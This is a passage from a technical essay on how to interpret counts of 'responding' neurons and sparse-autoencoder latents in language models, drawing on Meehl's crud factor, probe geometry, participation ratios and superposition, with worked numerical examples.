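| Total statements (T) | Ordinary z | Adjusted z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 3.17 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 10.03 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.3 | 1.00 |

At T = 10,000, the ordinary p-value is around 10⁻²³. The adjusted p-value is 0.32, so about a third of arbitrary pairs would have a correlation at least this strong. More data keeps raising the ordinary z but leaves the adjusted z at 1, because the sampling noise shrinks and the background variation doesn't. The two sources of variation are equal at T = 1/σ² + 3, which is 103 statements here. *Crud-Aware Test*, a companion page with a calculator, describes this as the point beyond which the ordinary test begins to flag crud as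 significant.

The adjustment can separate layers that the ordinary count cannot. In both of the layers compared earlier, 90% of neurons were significant with 1,000 statements per side. Against a background of σ = 0.1, a neuron needs a d of about 0.40 to pass. Practically none would pass in the layer where every d is about 0.145 in size, while about 56% would pass in the layer where d has a standard deviation of 0.70.

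All of this depends on σ, which Kording recommends estimating from the data where possible. Kording also gives a formula that uses the variances of the data's principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much variance each accounts for. It divides the square root of the sum of the squared variances by the sum of the variances. With 100 components of equal variance, σ is 0.1. The variances in real data are usually more uneven, and Kording assumes that they fall off as a power law. If 200 components have variances proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, σ is 0.22. Removing the 30 largest components lowers it only to 0.09, so statistical adjustment for broad influences leaves much of the crud in place.

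Kording also derives a minimum error rate for any test of this kind. If a causal effect would shift the transformed correlation by μ, a rule that uses only the strength of the association has an error rate of at least Φ(−|μ|/2σ), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. This minimum is 31% when μ equals σ and 16% when μ is twice σ, compared with 50% for guessing. More data cannot lower it, but a different design can, such as one that assigns the inputs at random or includes comparisons in which the cause is known to be absent.

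Bradley Efron's empirical null is an older method for replacing the textbook null with one estimated from the data, but it would fail in the truth study. It assumes that most units, usually at least 90%, are true nulls. The researcher fits a bell curve to the middle of the histogram of test statistics, uses that curve as the null distribution, and looks for units that stand out from it. This is sensible if a few hundred genes out of several thousand respond to a disease. If 90% of a layer responds, the middle of the histogram consists largely of responding neurons. In the layer where d has a standard deviation of 0.70, the t statistics have a standard deviation of about 16, and so would the fitted curve. About 5% of the neurons would exceed its 0.05 cut-off, which is what chance alone would give. Because Efron's null comes from the other neurons in the same contrast, the result would be the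 same whether the neurons were responding to truth or to the number of letters, so a background for the truth study has to come from other contrasts.

### Do a network's inputs carry crud?

Like Meehl's high-school seniors, statements have many attributes, and a researcher who sorts them by one partly sorts them by others. True statements might be shorter than false ones, use more common words or concern better-known places. Even small imbalances like these can produce significant differences in many neurons. Suppose the two sets differ by 0.2 standard deviations in each of 20 unrelated properties, and a neuron's activity changes by 0.2 standard deviations, up or down, for every standard deviation of each property. Each property then raises or lowers the neuron's d by 0.04, and the 20 contributions typically combine to about 0.04 × √20 = 0.18. With 1,000 statements per side, about 63% of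 such neurons would show a significant difference, even though none of them responds to truth.

Lykken argued that the many influences on psychological measurements don't mostly cancel out, because a few powerful ones affect nearly every measurement. One was the method of measurement. In a study of officer candidates, 101 variables contained five main common factors, which matched the kinds of test used, such as rating scales and perceptual-motor tasks. Another was a person's passing state, such as fatigue or anxiety, which can affect everything measured in a session. A prompt's format and the predictability of its words could have similarly broad effects in a neural network. Neurons also share inputs, so an imbalance that affects one is likely to affect many.

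The analogy is weaker when the researcher controls the inputs. Meehl could not change a student's religion, but a researcher can change the last word of a sentence and run it through the network again. The network's weights stay fixed, so the first run does not affect the second, whereas a person's first reading would affect the next.

In 1990 Meehl exempted pure experiments from the crud factor, because random assignment prevents subjects' existing attributes from correlating with the treatment. He mentioned in a footnote that Lykken and several graduate students thought the exemption too generous. Meehl himself had argued for their view in 1967. "Everything in the brain is connected with everything else," he wrote then, and almost any noticeable treatment will shift general states such as arousal or attention, which then affect performance on almost any task. He expected a large enough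 sample to show that hungry people name colours at a different speed from people who have just eaten. He thought such effects would usually be smaller than those in correlational research, but not zero.

Meehl's two positions concern different causes of crud. One is an imbalance between the sets of inputs, a flaw in the comparison that better matching can remove. The other is a treatment that disturbs the whole system, which would have widespread effects even in a perfect experiment. The second cause seems likely in a transformer because of its shared residual stream.

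A researcher working with a network can at least measure the background, which psychologists have mostly had to guess. The activity for all 2,000 statements is already recorded, so the researcher can sort the same statements by another real property, such as length or topic, and compute a new d for every neuron without running the network again. Randomly shuffled labels can't replace a real property, because they show only the differences that chance would produce, and crud is by definition more than chance.

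### How far minimal pairs help

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ by one small change, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Italy". Anything that depends only on the shared words is the same for both inputs. The last word still differs, but a balanced set of statements can control for this by using each country equally often in true and false statements.

If a neuron's activity is the sum of a value for the city (Paris 1, Rome 2) and a value for the country (France 3, Italy 5), its activity is 4 and 7 on the two true statements and 6 and 5 on the two false ones. Both averages are 5.5, so d is exactly zero. Meehl thought this would never happen in nature, but it happens here because the researcher paired each city with each country. The same cancellation occurs for word length, word frequency and any other property of the city alone or the country alone.

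It doesn't work for effects of the combination of city and country, and a non-linear neuron can turn separate preferences into such an effect. If the neuron subtracts 5 from the sum and sets negative results to zero, its activity becomes 0 and 2 on the true statements, and 1 and 0 on the false ones. The averages are now 1 and 0.5, even though the neuron has nothing to do with truth. Over many cities, chance differences like this tend to average out, but they persist if a neuron's preferences for cities and countries are related. For example, a neuron that responds to anything European would receive two European words or none in most true statements, but would more often receive just one in false statements.

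Some properties also change whenever truth does. "Italy" is a less probable ending than "France" after "The city of Paris is in", so the edit that makes the statement false also makes it more surprising. Surprise could be a general state that affects almost every neuron in a language model, much as arousal is a general state in Meehl's hungry colour-namers. Randomly assigning the two versions and running the kind of randomisation test that The Transmitter recommends would not separate truth from surprise, because the test would show only that the edit changed the neuron's activity, and the edit changed both. Separating them requires statements in which truth and surprise vary independently, such as the negated ones that Marks and Tegmark used.

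Minimal pairs can also increase the number of significant neurons. The two halves of a pair share most of their words, so a neuron's activity is usually similar on both, and a paired test removes the variation they have in common. If the correlation between the halves is ρ, the t statistic grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). For a neuron with d = 0.1 and 1,000 pairs, a correlation of 0.95 raises t from about 2.2 to 10, which exceeds the Bonferroni cut-off of 4.37. Meehl listed better experimental design alongside larger samples as a way to make a weak prediction easier to confirm, and minimal pairs are an example. Replacing loosely matched statements with minimal pairs could raise the share of significant neurons from 60% to nearly 100% while the true differences shrink. The improvement would be visible in the change in d, or in a comparison with an equally small edit that doesn't affect whether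 the statement is true, such as replacing "Paris" with "Lyon" in the statement about France.

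## Can a single direction make nearly every neuron respond?

A single direction can make nearly every neuron respond, even without any crud. Suppose that truth affects a layer only by shifting its activity a fixed distance along one direction. In a layer with two neurons, this single shift might raise one neuron's activity by 0.8 and the other's by 0.6, so both respond. A neuron's average activity stays the same only if the direction is exactly perpendicular to that neuron's coordinate axis. A direction that formed without regard to the neurons would practically never be perpendicular to any of their axes, so all 4,096 neurons would respond at least slightly.

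### One axis and 4,096 neurons

Let u be a vector of length 1 that points along the truth axis, with one entry, u_i, for each neuron. The average activity on true statements equals the average on false ones plus D × u. Around these averages, each neuron varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, so the spread along the axis is also 1 and the two sets are D standard deviations apart. Neuron i's two averages differ by D × u_i, which is also its standardised difference:

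d_i = D × u_i

Because u has length 1, the squares of its entries add up to 1 and average 1/N. A typical entry is therefore about 1/√N in size, or 1/64 in a layer of 4,096 neurons. If D is 3, a typical neuron has a d of 3/64 = 0.047. Guessing from that neuron alone would be right 51% of the time, compared with 93% for guessing from the position along the axis.

To find the share of significant neurons, assume that u is equally likely to point in any direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, use the fact that the entries of such a vector behave like independent draws from a bell curve. Here the curve has a variance of 1/N. A neuron's test statistic, z, is d_i × √(n/2) plus noise with a variance of 1, so across the layer:

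variance of z = 1 + nD²/(2N)

With 10,000 statements per side, the variance of the z values is 1 + 10,000 × 9/8,192 = 11.99, so their standard deviation is 3.46. A bell curve that wide has 57% of its area outside ±1.96.

| Statements per side (n) | Variance of z | Share of neurons significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.10 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 11.99 | 57% |
| 100,000 | 110.9 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,099.6 | 95% |

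The share depends on the ratio of n to N, so a layer twice as wide needs twice as many statements to reach the same percentage. Two models with equally well separated truth axes could produce quite different counts just because one is wider.

A D of 3 is only slightly higher than what researchers find in language models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the directions that best detect truthfulness and sentiment in three models. They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property lies further along the direction than a random example without it. The best directions scored 0.96 to 0.98. If both groups' positions follow bell curves of equal width, D is √2 times the standard normal quantile of the AUROC, which gives 2.5 to 2.9.

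In the hypothetical study, 90% of neurons were significant with 1,000 statements per side, but the table gives only 18% for that sample size. If the noise were independent between neurons, a randomly oriented axis would need a distance D of about 45 to make 90% of them significant, and a probe would then essentially never make a mistake. One axis can still explain the 90%, but only if the noise is correlated between neurons, as it usually is.

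### Random directions respond as often as neurons

Each neuron's axis is one of infinitely many directions in activation space. A researcher could equally choose a random direction w, also of length 1, and test whether true and false statements differ in their average position along it. The difference is D times the cosine of the angle between w and u. The noise along w has a standard deviation of 1, because noise that is equal and independent across neurons has the same spread in every direction. For a random w, the cosine has mean zero and variance 1/N, like the entries of u.

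So if the researcher replaced the 4,096 neurons with 4,096 random mixtures of them, about 57% of the mixtures would be significant at n = 10,000, the same share as for the neurons. The count reflects how far apart the two sets of statements are, and is not evidence that neurons are meaningful units.

The share of neurons with a significant response would depend on how the truth axis was oriented, whereas the share for random directions would be 57% for any orientation. If the axis ran along a single neuron, only that neuron would truly respond, and chance would bring the share of significant neurons to about 5%. If the axis had entries of equal size for every neuron, 91% of neurons would be significant. Comparing neurons with random directions can therefore provide evidence that the axis has a special relation to the neurons, which a count of neurons alone can't provide.

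*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) visually compared the images that most strongly activated individual units in a network trained on handwritten digits with those that lay furthest along random directions. It concluded that the two kinds of collection were similarly coherent, with the digits in each sharing a feature such as a particular stroke. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used an automatic measure of how similar a direction's top images are. Directions that they found by clustering the activity scored higher than individual neurons, both in an image classifier and in the visual cortex of monkeys. An untrained classifier also showed a gap, so part of the difference may have little to do with learning.

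### Why real neurons may be special

Whether neurons are interchangeable with other directions depends on the operations the network applies to them. Suppose two neurons have incoming sums of 3 and −3. ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. If we treat the sums as a point and rotate it by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, its coordinates become 4.24 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives 3 and −3 instead of 3 and 0, so the rotation changes the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of coordinates a privileged basis if some part of the architecture, such as a function that acts on each coordinate separately, makes features more likely to align with it.

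The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate all its activity, adjust the matrices through which layers read and write, and get a network with identical outputs. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves this for an idealised class of networks, in which two networks can do exactly the same thing even if no coordinate of one matches a coordinate of the other.

But some residual coordinates in trained transformers do stand out. Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of these sometimes took values beyond ±6, far outside the usual range. The extreme values disappeared under a random rotation, which spread each one over many coordinates. The team ruled out layer normalisation, the step that rescales activity between layers, as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. The most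 likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately.

Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus then trained the same small model twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next but does not depend on the choice of coordinates. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. It exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same performance. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) confirmed that Adam depends on coordinates by showing that it trains transformers less well when the space of weights is randomly rotated.

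A few neurons with high variance can distort a comparison between neurons and random directions. Suppose ten of the 4,096 neurons have standard deviations 20 times as large as the others. Each neuron's d is relative to its own standard deviation, so the number of significant neurons hardly changes. But every random direction gives some weight to those ten, and their noise roughly doubles its variance. At n = 10,000, about 45% of random directions would be significant, compared with 57% of neurons, even though the truth axis has no special relation to the neurons. Dividing each neuron's activity by its standard deviation before combining neurons into random directions removes this difference.

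de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how special residual coordinates are in 12 language models. For each unit in another model, they found the single coordinate that correlated with it best, checked the correlation on new sentences, and repeated the procedure after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 for rotated ones. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. They found similar gaps when they matched coordinates to brain scans of people reading, and to linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original coordinates in every comparison.

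The gap was close to zero before training and grew mostly late in training, which fits the evidence about Adam. Its small size suggests that random orientation is a reasonable approximation for residual coordinates. But a best match depends on the most suitable coordinate, so it is weak evidence about the typical one. Neurons that pass through a non-linear function may align with features more strongly than residual coordinates do.

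### Two averages always define one direction

A single direction can make thousands of neurons respond significantly, but so can several directions together. Finding a mean-difference direction doesn't show which is the case, because subtracting one average from the other gives exactly one vector, whatever caused the difference.

A direction can seem to separate two sets of statements even when the sets have no real difference. Suppose the researcher assigns the 2,000 statements to two sets by tossing a coin. Each neuron's two averages still differ by chance, and the difference has a variance of 2/n, where n is the number of statements per set. Across N neurons, the vector between the averages therefore has a length of about √(2N/n). With 1,000 statements per set, that is 2.86 standard deviations, nearly as long as the true difference of 3 in the one-axis model. This direction would separate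 the two random sets with about 92% accuracy if tested on the same statements, but its accuracy on new statements would be 50%.

Testing on new statements rules out chance, but it does not show that the property has only one dimension. A network could represent truth about cities, Spanish vocabulary and arithmetic along three perpendicular axes, one for each kind of statement, with a D of 3 on each. If a third of the statements were of each kind, the mean-difference direction would be at the same angle to all three axes. Each kind would have a D of 3/√3 = 1.73 along that direction, enough for 81% accuracy on new statements of all three kinds. The neurons' values of d would follow a bell curve, as they would with one axis, so you could not tell from the probe's accuracy or the number of responding neurons that there are three axes. A direction fitted only to cities would fail on arithmetic,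 so testing a direction on kinds of input it was not fitted to is more informative.

Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on X-rays, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) computed the mean difference between images with and without a drain, and penalised the classifier for relying on that direction. Penalising eight directions worked better than penalising one. Drains vary in side, course and position, and other cues, such as lines from a heart monitor, may accompany them. The mean difference combines these features into one vector.

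The vector may not even be reproducible. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split its data by topic into two halves and computed a mean-difference direction from each. In one model, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.858 in English, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In Yoruba, the average was only 0.105.

### Why a probe can point elsewhere

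In the one-axis model, the mean-difference direction is also the best direction for telling true from false, but this no longer holds when the noise in different neurons is correlated. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) give a simple example from brain recording in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One channel picks up the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, while another picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best classifier gives the two channels weights of 1 and −1. A researcher who took large weights as a sign of the signal would wrongly conclude that both channels contain it.

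Their numerical example works equally well for two neurons. Neuron 1 averages 1.5 on true statements and −1.5 on false ones, and neuron 2 averages zero on both, so the mean difference is (3, 0). Within each set, the neurons have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, so neuron 2 tends to be lower than usual when neuron 1 is higher.

The best linear classifier, known as the Fisher discriminant, multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the matrix of variances and covariances. The result is proportional to (1, 2), so neuron 2 gets twice the weight of neuron 1 although its averages don't differ at all. The effect on the separation is easy to check:

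| Direction | Difference between averages | Variance within each set | D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | 3 | 1.02 | 2.97 | 93% |
| Fisher discriminant (1, 2) | 3 | 1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42 | 4.63 | 99% |

Adding neuron 2 leaves the difference between the averages at 3 but cancels more than half of the noise. A probe's weights therefore show how to read a property from the activity, while the mean difference shows how the activity changes with the property. Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the change a pattern, and show how to convert one into the other. Multiplying the weights (1, 2) by the covariance matrix gives (0.42, 0), which points in the same direction as the mean difference. Neuron 2 has the larger weight even though its average activity doesn't change with the property, so counting the neurons with large probe weights can give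 the wrong number of responding neurons.

The two directions are far apart in real language models. Sadeghi and Becker compared a series of directions between the mean difference and a version of the Fisher discriminant adapted for limited data. The best probe among them had the AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 mentioned earlier, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. To test how well each direction changed the model's behaviour, they added it to the model's activity, with the strength set so that all directions disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe worked about as well as the mean difference.

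Probe weights are also less stable. In the English data from *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, mean-difference directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.858, while the weights of logistic-regression probes had a cosine of 0.516. Many different filters can cancel noise almost equally well, so a small change in the data can change which one the probe learns.

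Correlated noise also explains how one axis could produce the 90% in the invented study. D compares the distance between the two averages with the noise along the axis, whereas a neuron's d compares that neuron's part of the distance with its own noise. If activity varies more along the truth axis than along a typical neuron, the same D corresponds to a longer distance, and every neuron's d is larger. Let v be the noise variance along the axis divided by the average noise variance of a neuron:

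d_i ≈ D × √v × u_i

With D = 3 and v = 220, a typical neuron has a d of about 0.70 instead of 0.047, and 90% of the layer's neurons are significant at n = 1,000. The axis would account for 220/4,096, or about 5%, of the layer's variance within each set. That is a lot for one direction out of 4,096, but not implausible, since the largest component in Kording's example with 200 components accounts for 17% of the variance.

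This explanation weakens the researcher's claim. The directions with the most variance are likely to reflect broad influences such as topic, format or surprise. If truth correlates even moderately with one of these, the mean difference will point largely along its direction and most of the layer will respond. A single axis would then account for the 90%, but that axis might represent surprise rather than truth.

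### How many neurons does an axis use?

Since nearly every neuron may have some part in an axis, it helps to measure how evenly they share it. The usual measure, the participation ratio, comes from physics. According to *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian* (2015), physicists introduced it to classify vibrations in disordered crystals by the share of atoms that take part. Schaefer and Drossel (2025), in *Localized and delocalized modes on random geometric graphs in 1D*, use the following form, written here for an axis u:

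participation ratio = (sum of u_i²)² / (sum of u_i⁴)

For an axis of length 1, the numerator of the participation ratio is 1. With four neurons, the local axis (1, 0, 0, 0) has a ratio of 1/1 = 1. The evenly spread axis (½, ½, ½, ½) has fourth powers of 1/16 each, so its ratio is 1/(4/16) = 4. The axis (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) has a ratio of 1/(0.4096 + 0.1296) = 1.85, a little less than 2 because its two neurons contribute unequally.

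In a layer of N neurons, the ratio runs from 1 to N. A randomly oriented axis has a ratio of about N/3, because its entries vary in size and the larger ones count for more. The next table compares several axes in a layer of 4,096 neurons, again with independent noise and D = 3. The percentages include neurons that are significant by chance.

| Axis | Participation ratio | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
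|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 40 neurons equally | 40 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Half on one neuron, the rest random | 4 | 12% | 44% | 93% |
| Random orientation | 1,365 | 18% | 57% | 95% |
| All neurons equally | 4,096 | 18% | 91% | 100% |

The axis in the middle row has half of its squared length on one neuron and the other half spread at random over the rest. With enough statements, 93% of the layer responds, even though the axis's participation ratio of 4 suggests an almost local code. An axis can therefore depend heavily on a few neurons and still produce a count of responding neurons close to that of a fully distributed one. The count includes every entry large enough to detect, while the participation ratio mostly reflects the largest entries.

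Real directions seem to lie between the extremes. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 concepts in several families of language models, and the median participation ratio in the middle layers was in the hundreds for each family. For a layer a few thousand coordinates wide, that is well above what a local code would give but probably below what random orientation would give. A few extreme coordinates may be part of the reason. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) examined the mean-difference direction for refusing a request and found one to eight extreme coordinates, depending on the model, with all the others in the normal range.

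Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies the formula to the variances of a layer's principal components, which gives the number of dimensions the activity as a whole occupies. That number doesn't change if we rotate the coordinates, so it can't show how many neurons an axis uses.

Estimating a participation ratio accurately also takes enough data, because sampling noise adds a small random entry for every neuron. If the true axis runs along a single neuron with D = 3, the mean difference from 10,000 statements per side has a ratio of about 1.2, close to the correct value of 1. With 1,000 per side the ratio is about 3.6, and with 100 it is about 95, so in a small study an axis along one neuron could appear to be spread across dozens.

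## How does superposition affect the count in neurons and learned features?

Besides truth, a layer has to represent names, topics, grammatical roles and many other properties of text that can help a model predict the next word. But a layer of 4,096 neurons has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* showed how a small network can represent more features than it has perpendicular directions.

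The network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover the features. Each feature was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. When no feature was ever set to zero, the network kept the two most important, in perpendicular directions, and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, in directions that formed a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never kept more than two.

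In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature also produces readings along the other features' directions. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the activity measures 1 along feature 1's direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along each of the other two. The four unwanted readings are interference. ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, and subtracting 0.31 from every reading before applying ReLU removes the positive ones too. That leaves 0.69 for feature 1, which the network can raise again by using longer vectors.

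The method fails when features coincide. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. After the subtraction, only the absent feature remains. With five features that are each present 20% of the time, two or more coincide on 26% of inputs. At 10%, this falls to 8%. Sparse features can share neurons because they rarely interfere with each other. Larger layers can fit many more features this way, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

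Superposition doesn't by itself make most neurons respond to a contrast. N neurons can represent up to 2N features by using both directions of each neuron's axis, and any further features must involve at least two neurons each. Two might be enough, since a layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than eight million pairs. If each feature used one pair, changing a single feature would change the activation of only two neurons. The count is high only under dense superposition, where each feature spreads over a large share of the layer. Changing any feature then changes the activation of nearly every neuron, for the same reason that a change along a single randomly oriented axis does. In such a layer, a count of 90% for truth would be unremarkable, because the count for rivers or semicolons could be just as high.

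### Interference between features

Interference affects counts of features as well as counts of neurons when each feature is read linearly. The simplest such readout measures the activity's position along the feature's direction. Suppose that truth shifts the activity by D = 3 along its own direction, and that another direction represents whether a statement mentions a river. The river readout then shifts by D times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, even if rivers are equally common in the true and false statements.

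Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/64 in magnitude, so changing one feature slightly shifts the readouts of unrelated features, just as a change along a randomly oriented axis shifts individual neurons. A typical unrelated readout shifts by 0.047 standard deviations, which would reach the edge of significance with about 3,500 statements per side. With 10,000 per side, 57% of unrelated readouts would shift significantly. If the layer represented 100,000 features as random directions, about 57,000 would appear to respond to a change in one.

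Training can't remove interference altogether. For M directions in N dimensions, the average squared cosine between pairs is at least (M − N) / (N × (M − 1)). With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is therefore at least 0.0151, only slightly below the 0.0156 expected for random directions. But training can concentrate the interference in fewer pairs of features. If two features point in opposite directions, each interferes strongly with the other but needn't interfere with the rest. Features in the toy models often interfered with only a few others. If large models have a similar arrangement, fewer than 57% of the readouts would respond.

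### What a threshold removes

A sparse autoencoder should suppress most of this interference. Its encoder gives each latent a score, a weighted sum of the layer's activity, and the latent stays at zero unless the score is high enough. Its decoder assigns each latent a direction and adds up the directions of the active latents to rebuild the activity. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses the TopK rule, which keeps only the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Like the subtraction in the pentagon, this removes small unwanted readings.

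A shift of 0.047 can push a latent over a distant threshold because scores vary from token to token, and some are already close to the threshold. Suppose a river latent's score on tokens unrelated to rivers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the latent fires when the score exceeds 3. In false statements, it fires on 0.135% of these tokens. In true statements, interference raises every score by 0.047, so the latent fires whenever the noise exceeds 2.953, or on 0.157% of these tokens.

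The two classes' firing rates differ by 0.022 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is about √(2p/n), where p is the average firing rate, 0.146%, and n is the number of tokens per class. The threshold doesn't prevent detection, but it raises the n at which the difference equals 1.96 standard errors to about 225,000, which is 64 times as many inputs as the linear readout needed.

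Some latents have directions that are closer to perpendicular to the truth direction than others. If the directions are random, the share of unrelated latents that reach p < 0.05 is as follows.

| Tokens per class | Latents that fire above 3 standard deviations | Latents that fire above 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12% |
| 10,000,000 | 88% | 47% |
| 100,000,000 | 96% | 81% |

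These figures assume independent tokens. With the design effect of 20.8 from the earlier example of 100-token texts, a study would need about 4.7 million tokens per class to match 225,000 independent ones. Text is easy to collect, though, and a large enough corpus will make almost any latent statistically significant.

A count gives the river latent and a latent for truth itself equal weight, but the size of the response still separates interference from a latent that represents truth. With the same threshold, the truth latent would go from firing on 0.135% of tokens to firing on 50%, because a shift of 3 moves the middle of its bell curve to the threshold. The river latent's rate rises by only about a sixth, which corresponds to a d of about 0.006.

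In real SAEs, small shifts can switch some latents on or off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents that were active on the original stayed active. In a TopK SAE trained on GPT-2, the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it only 0.6%. One latent that was 0.022 above the cutoff fell from rank 128 to rank 155, when only the top 128 could be active. Raising this limit (k) from 32 to 128 also increased the share of inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff from 10% to 54%. A paraphrase changes many features at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of interference.

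Gao and colleagues may have seen interference more directly. One latent in their GPT-2 SAEs had a value of about 14.7 on the first token of a text, and much smaller values on later tokens with no apparent pattern. They conjectured that the smaller values were interference with the direction for first position.

TopK also links latents that don't interfere with each other. It keeps a fixed number of latents active, so if true statements switch on five extra latents, five others usually have to switch off. Those five would respond to the contrast only because the extra latents displaced them.

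In small studies, the threshold has the opposite effect on the count. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on an average token, and a researcher reads it at the last token of 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements. That gives 320,000 firings. In an exact test of firing rates, a latent needs at least six firings, all on the same side, to reach p < 0.05. At most 53,333 latents, or 72%, could therefore be significant, even with the most favourable distribution of firings. The same layer could have 90% of its neurons responding but only a small share of its latents, because most latents rarely fire.

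### Latents that are active much of the time

Most SAEs contain some dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on as many as half. Changes in their firing rates are easy to detect in a contrast. For example, a rise from 30% to 31% is barely significant with about 16,000 tokens per class, while the same proportional rise in a latent that fires on 0.135% of tokens requires about five million per class.

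Researchers have disagreed about whether dense latents represent anything or are a side effect of training the SAE. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this by training an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer language model, and finding the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the model's activity and trained a new SAE on what was left. If dense latents came from training alone, the new SAE should have developed them again, but it developed far fewer. Removing the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

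This is good evidence that something in the model's activity produces dense latents. It doesn't show that each latent has its own meaning, since several latents could span a subspace without any of them aligning with what the model represents there.

Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two of them to cover both ends of one axis. Gao and colleagues had noticed such pairs earlier and suspected an optimisation failure, because the less active member always seemed uninterpretable. Sun and colleagues found that most latents active on more than 30% of tokens had a close opposite, in both GPT-2 and Gemma and with two types of SAE, which makes a one-off failure less likely. A single axis can therefore be counted as two responding latents, one that fires more on true statements and one that fires less.

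Sun and colleagues devised a test for each of six roles that dense latents might play and ran the tests across the layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Class | What the latents follow | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10; whole text: all layers |
| Context-binding | Whichever idea is current in the text | Middle layers |
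| Nullspace | Activity with little direct effect on the next word, some of which controls how spread out the predictions are | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction in which activity varies most | Throughout the model |

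Context-binding latents seem to track different ideas in different texts. One pair switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. When the team pushed the model's activity towards one latent in a pair, the continuation often moved towards the idea that latent had tracked in that text. An AI judge found the result unclear in only 2–5% of cases when comparing the continuation with examples from the same text, but in 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. Such a latent could respond strongly to a contrast in one set of documents and not at all in another. The team could not rule out that these latents have a fixed but very abstract meaning.

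The evidence for a causal role is more precise for some nullspace latents. Removing the direction of one pair of these latents changed how spread out the model's predictions were, and the effect largely disappeared when the team froze the step that rescales activity before the output. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence.

One would expect several of these classes to differ between two arbitrary sets of text. If true statements are slightly longer than false ones, or contain more names, position latents and meaningful-word latents will respond. Dense latents are therefore likely to contribute to what Meehl called crud, but they're too few to explain a high count. At layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet latents make up 20% of all dense latents, so about 105 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents are dense, or 0.6%. They are more likely to distort a list of the most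 significant latents than the total count.

The taxonomy accounts for fewer than half of the dense latents, and the team suspects that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Correlated features and split features

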